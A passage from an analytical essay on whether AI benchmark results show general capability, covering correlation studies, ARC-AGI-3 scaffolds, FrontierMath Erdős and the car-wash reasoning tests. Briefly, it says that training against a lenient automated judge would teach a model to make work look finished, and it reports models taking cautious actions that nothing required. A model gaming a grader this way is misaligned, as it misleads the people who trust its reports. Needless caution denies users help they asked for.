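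How closely the formula reproduces the real scores is evidence about whether models have a single capability. The index itself is not, because the formula gives each model one number whatever the data look like. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, though they had fitted it to those same scores. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

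A harder test is whether the index can predict a measurement that was not used to build it. Ho and colleagues used the time horizons published by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. They fitted a line between index scores and the logarithms of time horizons on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Combining many tests seems to capture something that single tests miss. But the models in this comparison span several years, and almost any measure that rises with time would predict time horizons fairly well.

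### Separate skills that improve together

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson offered an alternative to Spearman's explanation of the correlations. He argued that tests can correlate without any general ability because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Krakauer lists this among several theories that treat the general factor as a statistical summary rather than a cause.

In Thomson's model, the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. If one test uses a random fraction $p$ of the elements and another uses a random fraction $q$, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{pq}$. For two tests that each use half the elements, this is 0.5, about the level seen in people. A single general factor with weights of $\sqrt{p}$ and $\sqrt{q}$ on the two tests would produce the same correlation. We therefore cannot tell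 from the correlations alone whether the tests share one general ability or many small ones.

Language models' scores on different tasks can correlate even if the tasks share no skills. Krakauer points out that people in a psychological study are separate individuals from a population, whereas developers design each model to improve on the last. Early models do badly across tasks and later ones do well, which raises the correlations.

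The four models from the first table could have arisen in two ways. The developer may have improved one underlying skill that helped with both arithmetic and translation. Or it may have had two teams working independently, one collecting arithmetic problems and the other collecting translations, and both got better at their work with each release. Either way, the scores would be the same, with a correlation of 1 between arithmetic and translation.

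The two histories lead to different results only when one team keeps making progress and the other doesn't. Suppose the developer closes the translation team and the next model scores 100 on arithmetic. Translation should rise to 90 if a shared skill produced the earlier gains, but stay near 75 if the skills are separate. The original four models include no such case, so adding more models like them would not help tell the two histories apart.

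Epoch AI describes the same two possibilities for real models. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can raise only that ability. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they pay for all of them because customers want them all. AlphaGo fits the contingent picture because it could only play Go. Early language models fit the deep picture because training on ordinary web text let them overtake programs specialised for particular language tasks.

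One way to make progress is to remove the effect of time and see how much of the correlation is left. In the four-model example, none would be left, because release order predicts both scores exactly. When Zhu did this with real models, release date accounted for about half the variation in the largest factor, and adjusting every benchmark for date cut that factor's share of the shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. A large general factor remained, so release date does not explain all of the correlation. But Zhu's adjustment cannot distinguish a shared ability from differences in how much developers invest in separate skills. A rich developer can hire better teams for both arithmetic and translation, and its models will beat a poorer rival's on both tests even if they came out on the same day.

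Model size may also explain why scores on different tasks correlate. Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. When he controlled for size, the average correlation between his puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, still well above zero.

Kearns also built a statistical model that takes size into account, and the dominant factor split into several, the largest three with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is illusory. However, his results point to the scale he used for the scores as the cause, because he had also converted them to one that allows for lucky guesses and for the ceiling at 100%. When he left size out, the converted scores gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Whether the data contain one big factor or three middling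 ones therefore depended on the scale, which is a reason not to read too much into any of the percentages in the table of studies.

Some evidence suggests that skills are partly separate. Claude was stronger at agentic work than at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as a small sign of the contingent world. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on their reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on their language modelling factor (−0.50). A single ability would have moved both scores in the same direction. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 29 models, and instruction training may change how a model responds to a test as well as what it can do.

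Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general component. A strong correlation would be hard to explain by developers investing in each skill separately, because none would have invested in that one. However, outsiders do not know what developers trained on, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models fail at them, which would bias the collection of benchmarks towards exceptions to the general pattern.

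### Ranking models and predicting results

Evidence that one model will do better than another on tasks neither has tried can help someone choose between them. Researchers and commentators often treat it as if it also showed whether a model will complete a particular task, which is what someone who already has a model wants to know.

A model's rank on one test is good evidence of its rank on another. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two models on one test has a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$ of also being better on another, where $r$ is the correlation between the tests. Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 gives a probability of 76%, compared with 50% for unrelated tests. The median correlation between rankings on Epoch AI's benchmarks is also 0.73, and it is nearly as high between categories, such as mathematics and coding, as within them.

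The 76% figure is for two models picked at random from a wide range. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, and its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Buyers usually choose between models released within a few months of each other, where the gaps are smaller and the correlation is probably weaker.

Zhu held out each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted the models' relative scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. With linear prediction methods, summarising those eleven with three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037, a modest gain given that the scores have a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better than three. The same three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the gain was not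 specific to economic tasks. Because the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors, the test does not show that academic scores alone can rank models at paid work.

Dhar and colleagues report that a model's score on ARC-AGI, which many researchers treat as a test of intelligence, did not seem to reliably predict its ranking on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. ARC-AGI scores also poorly predicted performance on three practical benchmarks, which cover question answering, extracting details from text, and programming. The researchers conclude that intelligence benchmarks fail to predict what people care about, and they use this to argue against realism, the assumption that an inner quantity lies behind a model's scores.

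Their charts cover too few models to support so broad a conclusion. Exceptions are normal even when two tests agree well. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at a correlation of 0.73, about eleven of those pairs would rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Small samples also leave the correlation very uncertain. If ten models gave a correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be from −0.4 to 0.8, a range that includes both no relationship and one as strong as in the large studies. Comparing only leading models makes a relationship even harder to detect, because their scores are close together.

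LMArena is also a questionable measure of practical ability, since voters may prefer an answer for its tone or length. The comparison shows that ARC-AGI alone is not a reliable guide for choosing between two particular models, but it doesn't show that scores on intelligence benchmarks are unrelated to practical performance in general.

A correlation is much less useful to someone who needs a particular job done, because it ignores how high the scores are. Suppose the four models in the first table also take a test of contract drafting and score 0, 2, 4 and 6 percent. Drafting correlates perfectly with arithmetic, so ranking the models by arithmetic also ranks them correctly by drafting, but even the best model fails 94% of the time on the drafting test.

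The Epoch index can convert a model's capability number into an expected score on a benchmark only if the benchmark's difficulty is known, and Epoch AI estimates difficulty from other models' scores. A new kind of task has no such scores. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models still score close to zero. The expected score is also an average over the whole benchmark, so a model with 150 points should solve 72% of ARC-AGI's puzzles, but the index does not identify which ones.

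Kearns ran an experiment that shows that the accuracy of such predictions varies. He set aside each of the 19 puzzle sets in turn and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the omitted set, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. This resembles forecasting what a new and better model will do.

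Kearns's predictions had an average squared error of 1.16, against 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. But the error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 5.88, about seventy times as large, for working out when a person was free to go somewhere. He could measure these errors because he had the true scores, and even his worst predictions used results from thousands of models that had already tried the same puzzles.

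## What does success show when models are trained for useful tasks?

All these correlations come from models whose developers chose what to train them on. A high score on one kind of work may therefore mostly reflect how much the model has practised it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that experimenters can get a system to any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough prior knowledge or data. If so, skill alone does not measure the ability to learn.

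### How a developer can buy skill

Chollet's main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. In the 1970s, many researchers expected a chess program to need similarly general abilities. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the things chess involves in people. But IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed none of these abilities because it searched through possible moves. Neither the program nor what its builders learned carried over beyond similar board games.

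Deep Blue's skill came from knowledge that its engineers built in. Skill can also come from data, which Chollet illustrates with a lookup table. The table stores situations from a video game with a good action for each, and in a new situation it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it will play any video game well. More data raises its score but doesn't make it better at handling situations unlike the stored ones.

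OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had a similar weakness. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet concludes that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks required. If one model learns to draft contracts from 50 examples and another needs five million to draft them equally well, the first learned far more efficiently. That difference doesn't matter to a law firm that only wants contracts, and Chollet agrees that performance on the task is the right measure when the task is the whole goal.

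*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to learning efficiently. But Chollet's objection does not depend on his definition, because the lookup table shows that training can raise a score on one kind of task without improving anything else. That example does not show how often this happens in language models. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence showed that neural networks could cope only with situations close to their training data, though he allowed that later systems might do better.

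### Useful, checkable work as a biased sample

Language models now get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that this works well on tasks where the model can start over, it can make a great many attempts, and an automated process can score each one. Fixing a software bug meets all three conditions if the software comes with tests, since a computer can run them after every attempt.

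Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks models are jagged, or uneven in ability, because training concentrates on fields where answers can be checked, and those fields therefore improve the most. Models improve quickly at mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers, perhaps past the level of top experts. Creative work, strategy and tasks that need common sense about a particular situation lag behind, because models improve at these only by imitating human examples or when training on other tasks happens to carry over. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, summarises the same view from a talk Karpathy gave in 2026.

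When a task's results are easy to grade, the task is easy to use for both training and testing. Developers also have a commercial reason to train on work that customers pay for. A benchmark of valuable, gradable work will therefore contain a disproportionate number of the tasks that models have been trained on most.

To see how large the bias could be, suppose that 30% of a task environment is easy to check and that a model succeeds on 90% of those tasks but on only 40% of the rest. Its generality is 55%. If nine in ten of a benchmark's tasks are easy to check, the model scores 85%. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would not narrow the gap, because a larger sample helps only if evaluators draw it at random from the whole environment.

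The bias should be smaller for benchmarks that are hard to grade quickly and accurately. Experts grade GDPval by hand, which is far too slow for a model that needs to practise thousands of times. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was too lenient with newer models, so training against it would partly teach a model to make work look finished. By Karpathy's reasoning, then, a high score on the Remote Labor Index is harder to get through targeted training than a high score on bug fixing, and so is better evidence of ability that carries over to other tasks. Developers can still train for it by paying people to create and grade similar projects.

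### How much one success is worth

We can express the effect of training with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. Suppose a model is either general, meaning that it does well across the whole task environment, or a specialist that does well mainly on the kinds of task its developer trained it for. Bayes' theorem says that after a success

$$\frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{specialist})} \text{ is multiplied by } \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{specialist})}$$

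Suppose the task is a kind of paid work that the developer targeted, and that a general model would succeed with probability 0.9 and a specialist with probability 0.8. Success is then 1.125 times as likely for the general model, so it moves even odds to 1.125 to 1, or a 53% chance that the model is general. Now suppose the task is held-out, meaning that neither the training data nor the training effort was aimed at it. Both probabilities would fall, but the specialist's would fall much more, so they might be 0.7 and 0.1. Success is then 7 times as likely for the general model, and it moves even odds to 7 to 1, or an 88% chance that the model is general. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

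| Task | General model succeeds | Specialist succeeds | Chance of "general" after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work that the developer targeted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Held-out task | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% | 25% |

Seventeen successes on the targeted work would provide as much evidence of general capability as one success on the held-out task, but only if the successes were independent. They usually aren't, because the same training may have produced them all. A failure on the targeted work would be more informative than a success, since it would lower the chance that the model is generally capable from 50% to 33%, while a success would raise it only to 53%.

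The usefulness of a task does not directly affect how well success on it indicates general capability. Pointless puzzles are often better evidence than paid work only because nobody has a commercial reason to train models on them. Paid work in an occupation that no developer had thought about would be as good a test as any puzzle.

This advantage disappears when a puzzle becomes well known. The answers are still useless, but a high score brings publicity, which gives developers a reason to train on the puzzle. They can also do so easily, because a puzzle with a correct answer meets all three of Karpathy's conditions. If training raises the probabilities for the puzzle to the same 0.9 and 0.8 as for the paid work, a success again raises a 50% probability only to 53%.

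### GPT-6 Astra and the ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) so that extensive training or built-in knowledge would not easily produce skill at it. Its puzzles assume only basic knowledge, as close as possible to what people have innately. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series under the name ARC-AGI, releases new versions as models improve. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. It therefore measures how much experience the system needed, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure.

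The scores rose quickly in 2026, but they also depended heavily on the scaffold.

| Model | Date reported | Games | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
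| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Semi-private | Provider's own features | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves when the record of the game got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, the score on the public games nearly tripled. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. People can solve every game, but the average person either doesn't finish or takes more actions than the scoring rule allows for full marks.

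ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which let it carry forward whatever notes it chose to write for itself, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long conversations. With the second scaffold, Astra scored 96.7% even when set to no reasoning effort. Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different scaffolds, and that TNW's own launch story made the same mistake. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

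ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare companies' models on equal terms, but Astra's 99.9% score is more informative about whether the model has the ability at all, because on Harding and Sharadin's definition a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some suitable conditions. Remembering one's own reasoning from one move to the next is hardly an unfair advantage, since the human players could do it too.

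Astra also learned the games with little experience. With the provider's features and at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra was expensive, though. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, whereas ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

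How strongly this supports general capability depends on whether ARC-AGI-3 was still held out, which outsiders cannot tell. OpenAI was studying the benchmark closely by July, but its post is about settings and contains no sign that it trained a model on similar games. If it did, the action count would leave out that experience, because it starts when the model first sees a game. Chollet similarly objected in 2019 to tests that gave systems new levels of a familiar game, because the developers knew in advance what kind of task to expect. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test than new levels because they each have different rules, but they share a format.

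Astra's result is therefore probably better evidence of general capability than a score on widely targeted work such as bug fixing. The evidence would be stronger if the games had been secret until September. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

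### After a failure becomes public

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (2025), Kaj Sotala described several tasks that leading models failed, such as a sliding-tile puzzle in which they made illegal moves. He took these failures as strong evidence that current methods would not produce AGI without a new breakthrough. He also predicted that AI companies might fix the failures as soon as they read about them. He wrote that if later models passed every test on his list, that would provide "zero evidence" that they could reach AGI.

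The position is consistent, though it can look like a way of never being wrong because it counts failures against the models and gives successes no weight. Publishing the tasks changes what a success means. When Sotala ran his tests, the tasks were probably held out, so a success would have been evidence for generality. Once the list is public, a developer can train on it. If every developer did so until its models always passed, general models and specialists would both succeed with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a pass would be no evidence of generality.

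But the evidence is exactly zero only in that extreme case. Companies have much less reason to train on one blog post's puzzles than on a famous benchmark, and if nobody trained on them, a later success is as informative as it would have been when the post appeared. In the comments, a reader reported that OpenAI's o3, which Sotala had not tested, solved the tile puzzle by writing a search program. If OpenAI had finished training o3 before the post appeared, that success could not have come from training on the post. But this was only one puzzle, and a specialist model trained heavily on programming might have solved it the same way.

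Sotala was less sure of the broader conclusion than of the point about evidence. He initially thought it about 70% likely that models trained to reason at length would not change that conclusion, but lowered this to 30% at most after discussion in the comments. He also said he would change his mind if making models larger improved their generalisation as fast as it once had.

Training on a task can also change a model's other abilities. Xie and colleagues (2024), cited by Sotala, trained language models on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The models memorised the training puzzles and struggled with slight variations, yet the training also consistently improved their generalisation. So training that helps a model solve a particular puzzle may also make it somewhat more general.

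Evaluators can check whether a model has overcome a published failure by writing new puzzles of the same kind and keeping them private. If the model passes the published puzzle but fails the private ones, its developer probably fixed only the published case. If it passes them all, it can at least do that kind of puzzle.

### The case from breadth

Chollet's lookup table works for a video game because someone can generate enough situations to cover the game. He admits that this is impractical for many valuable activities, and cites research in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive a car. This difficulty is a reason to credit today's language models with general capability, because people ask them for an enormous variety of things and no developer could have prepared for each request. A hundred skills can be combined three at a time in 161,700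 ways, so a model that handles most of these combinations cannot have practised most of them.

In terms of the earlier calculation, breadth matters because it includes held-out tasks. If two independent held-out tasks each have a likelihood ratio of 7, success on both raises even odds to 49 to 1, a probability of 98%. If a model keeps succeeding at tasks it wasn't trained for, the hypothesis that it is a specialist soon becomes implausible. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points to growing evidence that language models generalise beyond their training data. It also criticises researchers who treat a cognitive capability as something a system either has at a human level or lacks completely.

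A model that can combine skills it has practised separately is more general than Chollet's table, but it might still fail at a task that needs a skill it has never practised. Success on many combinations is therefore good evidence that the model will succeed on other combinations of the same skills, and weaker evidence about anything else. The general factor in models' scores is not conclusive evidence of general capability, since developers who work on many skills at once could also produce it.

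*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, Nature, February 2026) makes the boldest version of the argument from breadth, concluding that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the paper's criteria as breadth (ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each field). The criteria do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no human has either.

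Chen and colleagues grade the evidence in three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their main argument about method, which is that we do not look inside other people's heads when we assess them, and we credit individuals with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have already provided.

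Critics say that models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but Chollet's claim is about learning new tasks, and the player who mastered chess in a year will probably pick up Go faster. The disagreement is partly over whether "general intelligence" means what a system can already do or how fast it can learn something else.

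The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous post, objects to treating people and models alike. He argues that how a system came by its behaviour is legitimate evidence about what the behaviour shows, because a large enough lookup table could give good answers to any typed question without being intelligent. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance in a grocery store, but would need to look more closely if she knew that people had been making convincing imitations. We know that an unaided person's answers come from a human brain, and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text.

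Maudlin's point follows from the likelihood ratio. A person who wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad almost certainly has broad reasoning ability, because hardly anyone without it could win. A model without that ability is much more likely to win if its developer trained it on huge numbers of similar problems. The same medal is therefore weaker evidence of broad reasoning ability in the model than in the person. But Maudlin's argument has little force when a model succeeds at something its developer never targeted, so it does not show that the inference to general capability always fails for models.

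In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and models are not comparable black boxes. He writes that the known mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, is enough to explain their behaviour without intelligence, whereas nobody has a full explanation of human behaviour that leaves intelligence out. He would accept that a system had AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

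No computer program could meet that standard, because a program's mechanism always accounts for what it does. If neuroscientists one day fully explained the human brain, the standard would also imply that people are not intelligent. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text does not tell us how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

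Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI from flexible competence in new situations to success on benchmarks. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on closely similar data, so models can score high but perform worse in slightly different settings.

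Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts using different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgment, while the models gave confident answers. This is good evidence that the models were less cautious than people, a difference that a test with only easy cases would have missed. It is weaker evidence about general capability, because an overconfident model may still be able to do most things.

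Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite 2023 analyses finding that models could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, and a forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But models have improved greatly since 2023, and firms can be slow to adopt even very capable tools. The reply's stronger argument is that success on any number of heavily targeted benchmarks does not by itself establish general intelligence.

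### Problems with no known answer

A model cannot have memorised the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem, because nobody has found it yet. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI system settled a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and repeatedly failed to solve themselves. But one such success does not show how often models fail, because people tend to announce only successes.

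Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set out to measure the rate. Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose 68 that he considered difficult and important. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

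Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different scaffolds, each at a cost of more than $300. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing, and most of the remaining problems were still unsolved after two to five attempts each.

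The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. Much of that code formalized a known result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from any source. OpenAI had solved many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs. This is a much larger share than Astra solved in the benchmark run, but the two are not comparable. Epoch AI notes that companies have disclosed little about how they got their results, and we cannot calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts or how much computing a company used. Published solutions will also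 end up in the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends. None of the models it had tested by 29 October had training data recent enough to include a solution.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues had argued that such solutions do not show general intelligence. They note that some Erdős problems are open because few people have worked on them, and they cite the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that the AI proofs mostly search for and recombine existing techniques. The first objection has little force against Bloom's list, which includes only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The second may well be true, but combining known techniques to solve an unsolved problem is still generalisation. The table Chollet described could not do this, because it would have no stored solution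 to copy.

The results are much weaker evidence about ability outside mathematics. Proving theorems in Lean meets all of Karpathy's conditions, because a model can start again, make many attempts and have a computer check each one. A specialist model trained intensively on proofs might solve a few open problems and still be poor at planning a marketing campaign or advising a client. An original solution to a hard problem in business strategy would be stronger evidence of broad ability, but no computer could check it, and experts might disagree for years about whether it worked.

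## Can failures be confined to pointless tasks?

Training a model mainly on work that people pay for will leave it weak at other things. One could argue that these weaknesses don't matter, since a model doesn't need to count the letters in "strawberry" to fix software or draft contracts. The strongest version of this claim is that a model could fail only on pointless tasks, so nobody who relied on it would ever lose anything.

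Confining failures strictly to pointless tasks would require a model's answers to depend on who is asking. A researcher testing the model can type exactly the same question as a clerk filling in a form, and the model would have to get it wrong only for the researcher.

A more reasonable version of the claim is that perhaps useful work so rarely involves certain operations, such as counting letters or reading clock faces, that a model can be bad at them and still be almost as useful. Customers complain about failures that cost them money, and companies try to fix those, so the remaining failures should increasingly be ones that nobody minds. This version is false if the weaknesses that cause the well-known failures on pointless tasks also cause failures in useful work.

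### Requirements that nobody states

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car, and 42 wrongly said walk. He ran the test for Opper, a company that sells access to the models. When he asked each model ten times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people who had to pick one of two buttons, 71.5% chose to drive, about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer for a bad reason, claiming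 that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still voted to walk.

By contrast, IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* argues, according to R&D World's summary, that the failure reveals as much about the ambiguity of what a user intends as about reasoning. Someone who asks whether to walk has implied that walking is an option. If that were the whole explanation, the failure would be a quirk of one trick question.

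Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred walking to driving as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared a trip to a car wash, where the car is needed, with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car as essential would choose to drive to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking changed with distance in the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. The models treated the need for the car as one more consideration, which a short distance could outweigh. Six of the seven recommended walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The same pattern appeared for filling the tank at a petrol station and for replacing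 a flat tyre.

Li and colleagues also built 100 pairs of everyday questions. One question in each pair has an unstated requirement, and a small edit removes that requirement in the other. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. A model that always picks the cautious action gets every question with a requirement right without noticing the requirement. To correct for this, the researchers took how often a model chooses the cautious action when it is necessary and subtracted how often it does so when it is unnecessary.

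| | Cautious action when the requirement applies | Cautious action when it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested scored below the human raters, though the human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the questions. The models mostly erred by acting on nonexistent requirements, but they also sometimes missed real ones. When something had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

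Anyone with worn tyres has a use for that answer. So the models show the same pattern of behaviour on the pointless question and the useful one, though Li and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the models. This mistake does little harm, since a person who set off for the tyre shop on foot would soon notice it. The harm would be greater for someone who took the model's advice to use a cheap copy shop and found out at a government office that the shop could not certify documents.

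Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main problem. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 requests that hid an impossible premise among distracting numbers, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. These results do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had made a model fail. Models often noticed the problem and went ahead anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 86% of the cases where it had recognised the trap. When asked about the underlying fact without the task, such models could often supply it.

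In paid work, a requirement that a model misses is more likely to be written in a file than to be a matter of common sense. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that weak models on that benchmark overlooked whole files or handed in nothing usable, while strong models more often missed requirements in the original instructions or scattered across the source files. The Decoder describes the strong models as failing "more quietly". They passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

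These failures resemble the car-wash failure and plausibly share its cause, but that has not been shown. The car-wash question gives the model everything it needs in three short sentences, and the model gives too much weight to one of them. In AA-Briefcase the model has to find the requirement among thousands of emails and chat messages, and may never have read it. A better test would check whether the models that do worst on Li and colleagues' pairs also miss the most requirements in AA-Briefcase. The breakdown of failures also dates from June 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has since ranked first on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, but the ratings are relative, so they don't show whether newer models still miss such details.

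### Clocks, gauges and 3D models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts two results. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Halfbuilt (2026), a blog and not a strong source, identifies the ClockBench model as GPT-5.4. The Decoder reported a best score of 13.3% when ClockBench launched in 2025, so models have improved quickly.

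*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of photographs of real clocks, and GPT-5 did so for more than 20%, although few of the clocks showed that time. Advertisers usually photograph watches set to 10:10, so that time is probably much more common in the training images than any other. If so, the models were partly giving the most likely answer instead of reading the clock.

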